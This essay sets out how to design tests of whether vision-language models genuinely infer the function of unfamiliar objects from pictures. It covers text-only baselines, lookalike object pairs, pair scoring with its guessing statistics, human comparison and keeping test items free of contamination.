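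Every test with pictures therefore needs a text-only baseline, which is the score on the same questions without the pictures. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when it was told that the picture was missing and asked to guess, so removing the picture without telling the model is the stricter check. Some tests pass this check. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the accuracy of six models on the basic questions fell by 34 to 61 percentage points without the pictures.

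Researchers have tried other versions of this check. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a test in Polish, includes a condition that keeps the image and the answer options but removes the question. A high score would mean that a model can find the right option without the question. *Learning to Look* (2026) pairs each of 10,752 descriptions with the right image and with a mismatched one, so a model that uses the image should change its answer. In a test of function, the examiner could swap in a picture of another object and see whether the model still says the object strains tea.

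Asadi and colleagues filtered a microscopy test by deleting every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. Only 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

But those questions have five options, so a model that guesses will get 20% of them right. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, and the examiner would delete those even if the wording gave nothing away. All three models would have guessed wrong on the remaining questions, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 ended up below 20%. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute. Reporting the scores with and without the picture avoids the problem.

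An object's name can reveal as much as the wording of the question, so Jiang and colleagues hid it in their game of twenty questions. The examiner can measure the name's effect by giving the same item with and without it. The name should help a model that relies on recall, unless someone has altered the object. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to their altered pictures, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

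It's also worth asking the model, in a separate session, what the object is or what it most resembles. In the same session, the question could prompt the model to think of a familiar object. If the model calls the object a slotted spoon, the examiner can check whether its other answers are just facts about slotted spoons.

### Changing the look or the function

The best way to control for resemblance is to use objects that look alike but have different functions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of AI and video, recommends nearly identical pairs with different answers because a model can't get both right from general appearance. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a large test of this kind, in which people scored 92.9%, the best model of the time scored 40.2%, and guessing would score 25%.

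Researchers can find lookalikes automatically. Pi and colleagues used CLIP to choose objects that looked similar, and GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 89.7% to 66.5%. They also removed the backgrounds, since a model might recognise a bulldozer by the building site around it. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, accuracy rose by 21 points. An unfamiliar object should therefore appear on a plain surface, unless the test is meant to measure what the model infers from nearby objects, such as a tea set.

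The opposite control uses objects that look different but do the same job. Nwatu and colleagues grouped together beds, woven cots and straw mats, but these cannot rule out recall because people have written about all of them. An examiner could instead build two unfamiliar strainers, one from a pierced shell and one from a bundle of stiff wires. If a model recognises only the shell as a strainer, it may be relying on the holes.

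A broken part is a special case of a lookalike, and the examiner must also show the intact version to catch models that reject everything. The damage in the picture has to be enough to stop the part from working. Ten people gave the pictures in Zhang and colleagues' PhysToolBench an average of 1.78 out of 2 for realism, but a realistic picture can still show a crack that wouldn't let any air through.

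### Asking for more than a label

"It strains things" is easy to guess, so the examiner can also ask which part does the straining, what will happen if someone dips the object in a bowl of soup, and what would change if it were made of soft rubber. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) applies the same idea to videos of physical events, asking what happened, when and where, because models can give a plausible answer while pointing to the wrong part of the picture.

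Scoring the model's predictions is better than scoring its explanation, because a prediction is either right or wrong. Asadi and colleagues found that models wrote equally convincing descriptions whether or not they had received an image, so a good explanation doesn't show that the model used one.

Where possible, someone should then use the object, which shows whether the answer is right without relying on the examiner's opinion. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) tests a robot system's choices in three real settings and compares them with those ChatGPT-5.2 made from a picture of the same objects. But using the object also tests skill, so a robot that picks the right tool and then drops it should still get credit for the choice.

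### Sixty pairs of lookalikes

Suppose an examiner builds 60 pairs of unfamiliar objects. In one pair, both objects are shallow metal shells on bent stalks, with a dozen small pits in each shell. The pits go right through one shell but stop halfway through the other. The examiner photographs each shell from above and against a bright window, so that the difference is visible. The model has to predict what will be in the shell after someone lowers it into a bowl of water and dried peas and lifts it out:

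- peas but no water
- peas and water
- water but no peas
- nothing

The first answer is right for the pierced shell and the second for the other. In other pairs, the holes might be wider than the peas, or a mesh lid might keep the peas out. Each option should be right equally often across the test, or a model could learn to ignore some of them. The test could also include pairs that involve hooking, levering or rolling, with their own sets of four options.

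The examiner shows the two objects in separate sessions and counts a pair only if both answers are right. A model that guesses has a 1/4 chance with each object, so on average it gets 1/16 of the pairs right, or 3.75 out of 60. A model that gives the same answer for both lookalikes gets no pairs right, because the right answers always differ. If the examiner marked each object separately, that model could score 60 out of 120, twice the 30 expected from guessing.

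A model that guesses would get eight or more pairs right about 3% of the time, and ten or more about 0.4%. Ten correct pairs is therefore strong evidence that a model isn't purely guessing, but not that it is making physical inferences. If the model could rule out two wrong options for every object and guessed between the others, it would average 15 correct pairs. If it also saw both objects in a pair together and knew that their answers differed, it would average 30.

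Pair scoring can give much lower results than scoring each item separately. *PhysMind* (2026) tests systems on pairs of videos in which objects start in the same places but differ in a hidden property that changes the outcome. The best system was right about 59.64% of the videos, but it got both videos right in only 27.09% of the pairs, 4.17 points better than guessing. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 36% of the pairs right (0.5964²). The lower figure suggests that it often gave the same answer for both videos. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than guessing on the pairs.

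The examiner can separate the possible explanations for a model's success by adding a few variations to each pair. The table shows the results expected from a model that relied on only one method.

| Method | Lookalike pairs right | Different-looking objects with the same function | After hearing a name or the maker's purpose | After a change to a part or material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | About 4 if it recognises nothing; none if it takes both for the same known object | Right only for kinds it knows | Much better with a true name | Keeps the usual answer |
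| Resemblance | Close to none | Mostly wrong | Switches to the use of whatever the name suggests | Keeps its answer unless the object looks very different |
| Reasoning about the maker | Right when the difference looks deliberate | Right when the purpose is obvious | Follows the stated purpose, even if the object can't serve it | Still gives the original purpose |
| Physical inference | Most of them | Mostly right | Predictions hardly change | Predictions change to match |

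The maker's purpose is especially useful for separating the last two. If the examiner says that someone made the unpierced shell to drain peas, a model that relies on the maker's purpose will predict that the water runs out, while one that reasons from the pits will predict that it stays in. A person could sensibly answer that the shell is for draining peas but won't drain them, so the examiner should ask separately what the shell is for and what it will do.

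Real models will probably mix methods, and a low score can have other causes. A model that can't see whether the pits go through will fail however well it understands water. The examiner should ask about the pits directly, in a separate session. If the model is right about the pits but wrong about the peas, the problem is more likely to be its physics.

Sixty pairs is also a fairly small test. A model that gets 45 right scores 75%, but its true success rate on similar pairs could easily be anywhere from 63% to 84%. The test could therefore distinguish a good model from one that is guessing, but it couldn't show that a model that got 45 pairs right is better than one that got 40.

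### Comparing with people and repeating the test

People should take the same test with the same photographs, partly to find out whether the questions are fair. If most people can't tell that the pits stop halfway, a model's failure on that pair means little. The examiner should also ask them whether they have seen anything like the objects before. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) asked people the same question about reasoning puzzles, and separately reported the mistakes of those who hadn't seen each puzzle. It also used newly written puzzles, because many people already knew the public ones.

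A person's wrong answer may be a slip or a real misunderstanding. To find out which was more common, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 more people and later retested them on the questions they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, which suggests that many of the mistakes weren't just slips. Models need repeated trials for the same reason, with the options in a different order each time. If a pair counts only when the model gets it right in two separate runs, guessing would average 0.23 pairs out of 60.

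Similar care is necessary when people decide which answers are correct. For *RoboGAZE* (2026), a test of how well AI models find mistakes in computer-generated videos of robots, two people independently labelled every clip. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a mistake was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For mistakes of physics, such as a gripper passing through a cup, it was 0.63. If two trained people can't agree on what happened, there is little point in marking a model wrong. With real shells and peas, the examiner can check the answer by trying them.

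### Keeping the objects new

Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated tests because later models may train on public ones. ARC Prize keeps most of its ARC-AGI-3 games unpublished. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so even a private test is safest on its first use.

Making the items after the model's release gives a stronger guarantee against recall. *RoboGAZE* uses 914 clips, all generated for the test and none previously published. The paper notes two ways information could still leak. First, the instructions and opening images came from public datasets, so a model might recognise a scene. The paper argues that this could help the model infer the robot's goal, but not whether the attempt went wrong. Second, there are plans to publish the list of mistake types, which later models could learn.

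The researchers made 160 of the clips after every model they tested had been released and after they first had access to those models, which rules out contamination for those clips. They also recorded the exact version of each model so that others can make the same check. Their method for finding mistakes beat the best alternative by 12.4 and 13.0 points on the two groups of newer clips, compared with 11.3 points overall, so contamination doesn't explain its advantage. Both methods scored lower on the newer clips, but those clips came from different video generators, so the drop isn't clear evidence that contamination had raised scores on the other clips.

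If the examiner builds the 60 pairs after a model's release, the model can't recall those objects. It may still match a shell on a stalk to a ladle, so the test needs lookalikes too. If the shapes are computer-generated, the examiner could prove their date to outsiders by publishing the program and the rule for selecting shapes in advance, then using the numbers from a later public lottery as the program's random seed.
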